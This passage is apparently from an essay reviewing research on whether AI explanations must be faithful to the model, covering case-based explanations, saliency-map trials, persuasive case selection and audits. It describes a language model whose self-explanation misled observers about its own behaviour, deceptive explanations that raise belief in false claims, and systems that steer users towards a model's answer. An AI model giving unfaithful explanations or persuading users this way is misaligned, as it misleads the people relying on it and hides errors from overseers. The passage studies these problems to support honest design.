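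The results are for estimating a house's price from its year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. Hullman and colleagues measure the results in mean absolute percentage error. People's estimates already contained much of the information in these features, so an explanation can improve them less than you would expect from the first figure.

Neither of the first two calculations includes the explanation, so a faithful explanation, an unfaithful one and a random one would all get the same value if they used the same features. These measures can identify tasks where no explanation is likely to help, but only the behavioural measure can show which explanation works best.

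The calculations are also difficult for images. If every X-ray in the data is unique, a rational user who knows the data can identify each one and give the right diagnosis every time. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar examples, and they check that the user does about as well on data not used to learn the strategy. The results then depend partly on the grouping, which again requires deciding which X-rays are similar.

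*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same approach to support something close to the third premise. It argues that designers can produce better explanations by considering what information a signal gives about the outcome that matters, not just about the model's prediction.

### Knowing when to distrust the model

The example with the edge of the film shows that the third premise is too strong. That explanation contained no useful information about the patient. It helped only because it faithfully described the model's computation, and a random version would have been worthless.

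It also helped the doctor without letting her verify the diagnosis. She learned only that the model was unreliable on that X-ray. Fok and Weld give a similar example of an experienced photographer who overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it tends to be wrong there. The photographer does this without checking the camera's calculation.

They also recognise that explanations can expose a bad reason, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but give two reasons why this often fails to help. A model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the user sees nothing wrong with the explanation. It can also be right for a bad reason, so the user may reject a correct answer, and either way must solve the problem without help. The doctor in the example rejects some correct answers, since the model is right on 8 of the 20 X-rays where she ignores it.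 She still gains overall because her own reading is right on 14 of them.

One could repair the premise by weakening it to say that an explanation helps if it reveals something about the right answer or about how likely the model is to be wrong. This premise still doesn't require faithfulness. In the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, users could tell from highlighted punctuation marks exactly when to distrust the model, even though the highlights didn't describe its reasoning. But to build that system, a developer would have to know already which answers were wrong, and could then correct them instead. In practice, a warning about the model's errors usually has to be based on something true about the model.

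What people are told about a case must be true, but it doesn't have to explain why the system chose that case. In the income and biography tasks, the warning came from the model's mistakes on the cases shown, so the answer printed beside each case had to be the one the model actually gave. Such cases may still be faithful in the sense that they help predict the model's behavior, because its mistakes on two similar people help an observer guess what it will do with a third.

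The argument therefore works better against some senses of faithfulness than others. A case can help without having determined the prediction, influenced it in training or been near the example in the model's representation. It is harder to see how a case could alert someone to the model's errors without providing any accurate information about how the model behaves.

### A trial with faulty explanations

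Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether people do worse when an explanation doesn't match the model in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. In a randomised trial, 1,058 online participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Most groups also saw a prediction from the same accurate model, and some saw a map that coloured the pixels by their supposed importance.

The faithful maps came from the model that made the predictions and mainly highlighted facial details such as the area around the eyes. A second set came from a different model that Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. Those maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third set highlighted random areas near the border of the photograph.

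| What participants saw | Average error in years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Model's prediction | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and faithful map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Prediction and map from the other model | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

The prediction reduced people's errors, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The average error was 8.0 years both with the faithful maps and when the model was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, even when its prediction was poor. People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed on a seven-point scale, giving the faithful maps 5.37, the maps from the other model 5.05 and the random maps 4.71.

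Every map accompanied predictions from the same model, so the trial varied the quality of the explanation without changing the quality of the advice. It is therefore good evidence that replacing a faithful map with a faulty one did not have a large effect in this task. A smaller effect remains possible, because Chu and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about one year, and the faithful and random groups differed by 0.7 years.

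The trial can't show that a *useful* explanation need not be faithful, because even the faithful maps did not clearly help. The verification theory would predict this, since knowing that a model used someone's eyes to estimate their age doesn't let a person check that the age is 43. The faithful maps may also have contained useful information that participants did not know how to use. Participants had only a short guide to interpreting the maps, and each made about ten guesses.

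The faulty maps also made it look as if the model relied on the wrong parts of the image, when the predictions came from a model that relied on faces. Participants who ignored the maps were therefore right not to lose trust in the model. To test whether explanations help people detect a bad model, a trial would also have to include predictions from a bad model, with maps that revealed its faults.

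Cases would allow a better test of the argument, because a case selected by a different model can still have its true label and resemble the new example. Researchers could show two groups the same predictions, but select one group's cases using the predicting model's representation and the other's using another model's. They would first check that people found both sets of cases equally similar to the new examples. If both groups made equally good decisions, including when the prediction was wrong, then faithfulness, in the sense of nearness in the predicting model's representation, would not have made the cases more helpful.

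## Persuasion and the argument for requiring faithfulness

Liu and colleagues would object to letting a second model choose the cases even if people decided equally well with both sets. They consider it persuasion to support one model's prediction with cases that another model found, and warn that this could mislead or even deceive the decision-maker. They also argue that making people as accurate as possible is not the only goal, because a system could achieve that by manipulating them.

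Persuasion can wrong a user in several ways, however, and faithful cases prevent only some of them.

### False claims, one-sided cases and missed errors

An explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its prediction. For example, a screen might show "pneumonia, because of this X-ray" when a separate network chose the X-ray. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes neighbours shown beside another kind of model's prediction as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the one that made the prediction. A user may mistake the surrogate's cases for the original model's reasons.

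Liu and colleagues propose training one representation for both tasks. It would then be true that the model represents the two X-rays similarly, but the sentence on the screen would still be false, because an ordinary classifier doesn't use any stored X-ray to reach its answer. A single representation therefore removes the false claim only if the text on the screen is limited to describing that similarity.

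A display can also mislead by showing a one-sided selection of true cases. In the first example of five stored X-rays, the model answered "pneumonia", and persuasive decision support showed B, a case of pneumonia, beside D, the healthy chest farthest from the new X-ray. Both diagnoses were correct, and both distances came from the classifier. But the display left out A, a healthy chest that was the closest of the five. A doctor who sees only B and D will think that healthy chests look nothing like her patient's, even though both cases are faithful in the sense of nearness.

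Showing the nearest case from every class would bring A back, but it can make the evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't. If 18 of the 20 nearest X-rays are healthy, the doctor still sees one healthy chest and one case of pneumonia. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their displays may give people a distorted impression of the data as a whole. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations* mentions the option of also reporting how the classes are distributed among the nearest neighbours, so the doctor would know about the other 17 healthy chests.

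Finally, a display can make the model's errors harder to catch. Even an honest display chosen by a fixed rule can do this, as when a badly written "4" appears beside an equally badly written "9". Withholding the prediction doesn't necessarily help, because the cases can reveal it. Liu and colleagues' insect simulation included a simulated person who compared insects only by features irrelevant to the species. This person was right 75.9% of the time with neutral cases from the human-compatible representation, but 100% of the time with persuasive ones. Although the person had no useful knowledge and never saw a prediction, the persuasive cases led them to the answer of a classifier that was practically always right. The cases would have led them to its mistakes just as easily.

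The same person was right only 70.4% of the time when shown persuasive cases from the classification-trained representation. Training one representation for both tasks therefore makes persuasion more effective, as it did in the experiments with real people. This training lets a developer say truthfully that the cases come from the model, but it also helps the developer steer users.

### When persuasion improves accuracy

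Whether steering people towards the model's answer improves their decisions depends on how often the model is right. Suppose each X-ray has two possible diagnoses, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. With persuasive cases, people choose the model's answer 95% of the time, whether or not it is correct. With neutral cases, they choose it 85% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The table shows what would happen with 100 X-rays.

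| | Persuasive cases | Neutral cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right on 90** | | |
| Right answers accepted | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0.5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total correct | **86** | 81.5 |
| **Model right on 60** | | |
| Right answers accepted | 57 | 51 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Total correct | 59 | **71** |

With the better model, persuasion gives the higher accuracy even though people catch almost none of its errors. With the worse model, neutral cases are far better. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, the two policies do equally well when

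$$0.95a+0.05(1-a)=0.85a+0.5(1-a)$$

which gives an accuracy of about 82%. An experiment with a model above that level would favour persuasion, and the same experiment with a model below it would favour neutral cases. Accuracy in one test therefore can't settle which policy is better. (With the 90% model, both policies do worse than using the model alone.)

Some errors may also matter more than others. With the 90% model, persuasion leaves 9.5 of the model's errors uncorrected and leads people to reject 4.5 right answers, compared with 5 and 13.5 for neutral cases. If an uncorrected error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection, neutral cases are better despite their lower accuracy. That might be true if the model's errors were mostly missed cases of pneumonia and the needless rejections mostly sent healthy patients for another scan.

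Persuasion also hides a decline in the model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital installs the model that is 90% accurate, but a change in the hospital's X-ray equipment lowers the accuracy to 60%. With neutral cases, the share of X-rays on which doctors disagree with the model would rise from 18.5% to 29%, and the hospital could notice the increase. With persuasive cases, doctors would disagree on 5% both before and after the change.

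These are good reasons to avoid persuasive selection, but not to require faithful cases. A designer could select neutral cases with a separate similarity network, or persuasive ones with the classifier's own representation. An argument for requiring faithfulness needs a reason to care about what the model did, beyond whether people can reach the right diagnosis.

### Learning where a model fails

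A doctor who works with the same model for months can learn where it tends to fail and override it there, but only if the cases she sees help her predict its behavior. Suppose the model relies partly on the grain that portable X-ray machines leave in images. If a separate network picks the cases and keeps showing her X-rays with similar-looking lungs, she may conclude that the model compares lungs and trust it on portable X-rays when she shouldn't.

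Developers can choose examples to teach people about a model. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that a person who has seen the model succeed or fail on one example will expect the same on similar ones. They use this assumption to select a small set of examples that represents the model's strengths and weaknesses. Crowdworkers first solved the selected examples and then answered questions with the model's help. Performance improved among workers who drew the right lessons from the examples, but those workers may also have been more careful than the others.

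*I-CEE* (2023) proposes choosing example images to suit a user's expertise. It measures success by how often the user can predict the classifier's answers.

$$\text{simulatability}=\frac{\text{number of test images where the user's guess matches the classifier's answer}}{\text{number of test images}}$$

In the simulations, a second model stands in for the user and learns from the selected images, each labelled with the classifier's answer. These labels teach someone to predict when the classifier will answer "pneumonia", whereas recorded diagnoses would teach them to recognise the disease. A doctor needs to see both the classifier's answers and the diagnoses to learn where the classifier fails.

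### Predicting a classifier from similar cases

Two experiments tested whether similar cases help people predict a classifier's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five kinds of explanation for models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. One of their models gave each input the class of the closest prototype. Participants saw that prototype, the score for the predicted class and up to six scores for important features. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

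In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They made the predictions again after studying the same examples with explanations. Accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower with prototype explanations, which is consistent with no effect. In the other test, participants saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would classify an edited version of that input. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in this test by 9.5 points (p = 0.032) from an average of about 63%.

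Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer. But the 9.5-point gain was the only significant result among ten comparisons (five kinds of explanation in two tests). If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Participants also saw feature scores with the prototype, so the case itself may not have caused the gain. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

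In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested neighbours more directly. They asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 images as related to baseball. Participants also labelled each image themselves and then learned the classifier's answer. In the first block of 20, everyone saw the images without neighbours. In the next two blocks, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours, chosen using a two-number summary of the classifier's features.

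| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, image only | Correct predictions out of 20, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the last block was highly significant. But the classifier was right on 14 images in every block, so someone who knew the true labels and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. People who saw the neighbours scored only slightly higher. They did best when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose.

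Seeing neighbours also made people less accurate when they labelled the images themselves. They labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may have begun to see the images more as the classifier did. If the same happened to a doctor, the cases might help her predict the model's answer but make her less able to tell when it was wrong.

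The two experiments provide some evidence that cases can have predictive value. Neither compared neighbours from the model with neighbours from an unrelated model, so they can't show how much of that value depends on using the model's own representation.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

A larger body of evidence comes from experiments on the explanations language models write for their own answers. These experiments did not test case-based explanations, but one compared the model's explanations with an outsider's.

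Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 language models on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other language models acted as observers. Each observer saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details, both with and without the model's explanation. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, an explanation that mentions age should help the observer predict the change. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions and measured how much the explanations improved the predictions, as a share of the greatest possible improvement.

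$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they fix 9 of the 30 wrong predictions in every 100, a normalized gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain varied by topic, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

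Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight.

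Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The differences were small, but self-explanations were consistently better, as one would expect if a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
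|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, which weakens the argument that an explanation must come from the model to have predictive value. This result may not apply to case-based explanations, though. Language models learn from similar text and may answer for similar reasons, whereas a network trained to imitate laypeople's judgments of similarity could have little in common with a pneumonia classifier.

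Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also included human observers. They showed people a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question, even if they thought that answer was wrong. For example, someone who had seen its answer about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might have to predict its answer about a sports car. The human study used 50 questions with seven variations each, and people predicted more accurately when they could read the robot's explanation.

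In the tests with language models as observers, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. With the weaker observer, the average gains were 31.5 and 30.2 percentage points. An explanation can therefore help someone predict the next answer without recording the steps that led to the current one. Learning about a model over time requires accurate information about its behaviour, but not an account of its computation.

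### Auditing a model

Someone who wants to repair or inspect a model needs to know more about how it works. Shanklin and colleagues describe a developer who uses an explanation of an error to find and correct the model's reliance on a misleading feature. An unfaithful explanation could send the developer after the wrong feature. When the explanation consists of cases, a developer looking for mislabelled X-rays needs cases that are faithful in the sense that they influenced the model. A similarity network might return lookalikes whose labels are correct, and a classifier's nearest neighbours might not be the cases that caused the error either.

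An outside auditor also has to consider that the company may be dishonest. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes, claims that a model recommended the refusal and invents an explanation. In another hypothetical case, an insurer's model uses health information illegally, and the insurer leaves that information out of its explanations.

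Some deception is provably undetectable from answers and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations, nobody can detect this without knowing what a cat or a dog looks like. Other deception can be detected from the model's answers. For example, if an insurer says that its model ignores a certain illness, an auditor can disprove the claim by finding two applications that differ only in that illness but get different answers.

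Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model, so that they can compare its explanations with what it does. An auditor who also had the stored X-rays could recalculate which were nearest, or use the training data to estimate which had the most influence. The cases shown to the doctor would not have to serve this purpose, so a hospital could give auditors access to the classifier and use a separate network to help doctors, as long as it recorded which system chose each case.

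### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A person affected by a decision usually can't inspect the model and has to rely on the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the American rules on refusing credit, and the purposes behind them, require the stated reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. They discuss lists of reasons, but the same concern applies to explanations that use cases.

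Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because she uses too much of her existing credit. A similarity network then finds an earlier applicant of her age and with her job who was also refused. The record is genuine, but she may conclude that her job counted against her and never check whether the lender recorded her credit use correctly.

If earlier cases determined a model's decision to reject a loan applicant, she should see those cases. With an ordinary classifier, the lender could instead show her an approved applicant who differs from her mainly in credit use, but this would be useful only if the model would approve her after the same change. How well the example predicts the model's decision is then more important than how closely the other applicant resembles her.

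When the model's prediction is withheld, the decision that needs explaining is the user's rather than the model's. If a doctor sees one X-ray from each class and makes the diagnosis herself, she can tell the patient which X-ray she relied on and why. Her explanation can be honest regardless of which network selected the X-rays. But the network still determined which X-rays she saw, so someone reviewing the diagnosis would need to know how it selected them.

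### Trust, deception and disclosure

In their position paper *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that how much faithfulness matters depends on how people will use an explanation. They warn that in medicine, an unfaithful explanation could lead to the wrong treatment if a doctor accepts it without checking. They discuss language models' explanations and did not test case-based ones.

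Experiments on deception suggest that people often don't check, or can't tell when something is wrong. Schneider and colleagues had online participants judge whether film reviews were correctly classified as positive or negative, with the supposedly important words highlighted. For some reviews, they reversed the model's classification and highlighted words that supported the false one. After excluding careless participants, they had 3,500 answers from 140 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.74 for honest classifications and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant, but very small for a task in which people could read the reviews themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much the highlighting affected agreement, because everyone saw it.

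*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Its participants rated the accuracy of statements using AI feedback that was sometimes deceptive. Neither experiment used cases. A deceptive case might be harder to notice than a false statement, since the image and its label can both be genuine.

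One remedy for an unfaithful case is to tell users how the system chose it. The screen could display this message: "A separate system chose these X-rays because they look similar. They do not show why the model predicted pneumonia." This would remove the false claim about the model, but it would not correct a one-sided selection of cases.

It would also work only if people took the notice into account. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested something similar with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw images with highlighted regions that supposedly explained a model's answer, along with a score for how faithful each explanation was. The models were imaginary, and the researchers described them all as 97% accurate. The researchers drew the highlights themselves, either on the relevant part of the image or elsewhere, and assigned very high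 or very low faithfulness scores. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale that the researchers converted to numbers from −2 to 2.

The table shows how much each change raised the average recommendation for chest X-rays.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights in the relevant place, high faithfulness score | **+1.81** | +0.23 |
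| Highlights in the relevant place, low faithfulness score | **+1.11** | 0 |
| High faithfulness score, highlights in the relevant place | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High faithfulness score, highlights elsewhere | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the score was low, the highlights were almost worthless as evidence about the model, yet their position still strongly affected the doctors' recommendations. Han and colleagues conclude that experts trust explanations that agree with what they know, while laypeople rely on faithfulness. The claim about laypeople is less certain, because the students' X-ray results were not significant. The main support for it is a butterfly task in which the doctors served as the laypeople, along with students' comments that they used the score because they couldn't judge the highlights.

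The experiment used highlights, so doctors might respond differently to past X-rays. But it is still a reason not to rely on a notice. A doctor who sees an X-ray that looks just like her patient's may take it as support for the model even if the screen says that another system chose it.

Users also can't easily check whether a notice is accurate. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that a person can't readily confirm that a case is the nearest one without access to the whole stored set. It also proposes measuring consistency, which is how often inputs explained by the same case also receive the same prediction. A hospital could calculate this in advance and print a line beside each X-ray such as "When this is the closest case, the model answers 'pneumonia' 97% of the time." This would give the doctor definite information about the model's behaviour,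 even if a separate network chose the cases. She would also need to know how often those answers were correct, because the model might answer "pneumonia" every time and still be wrong.
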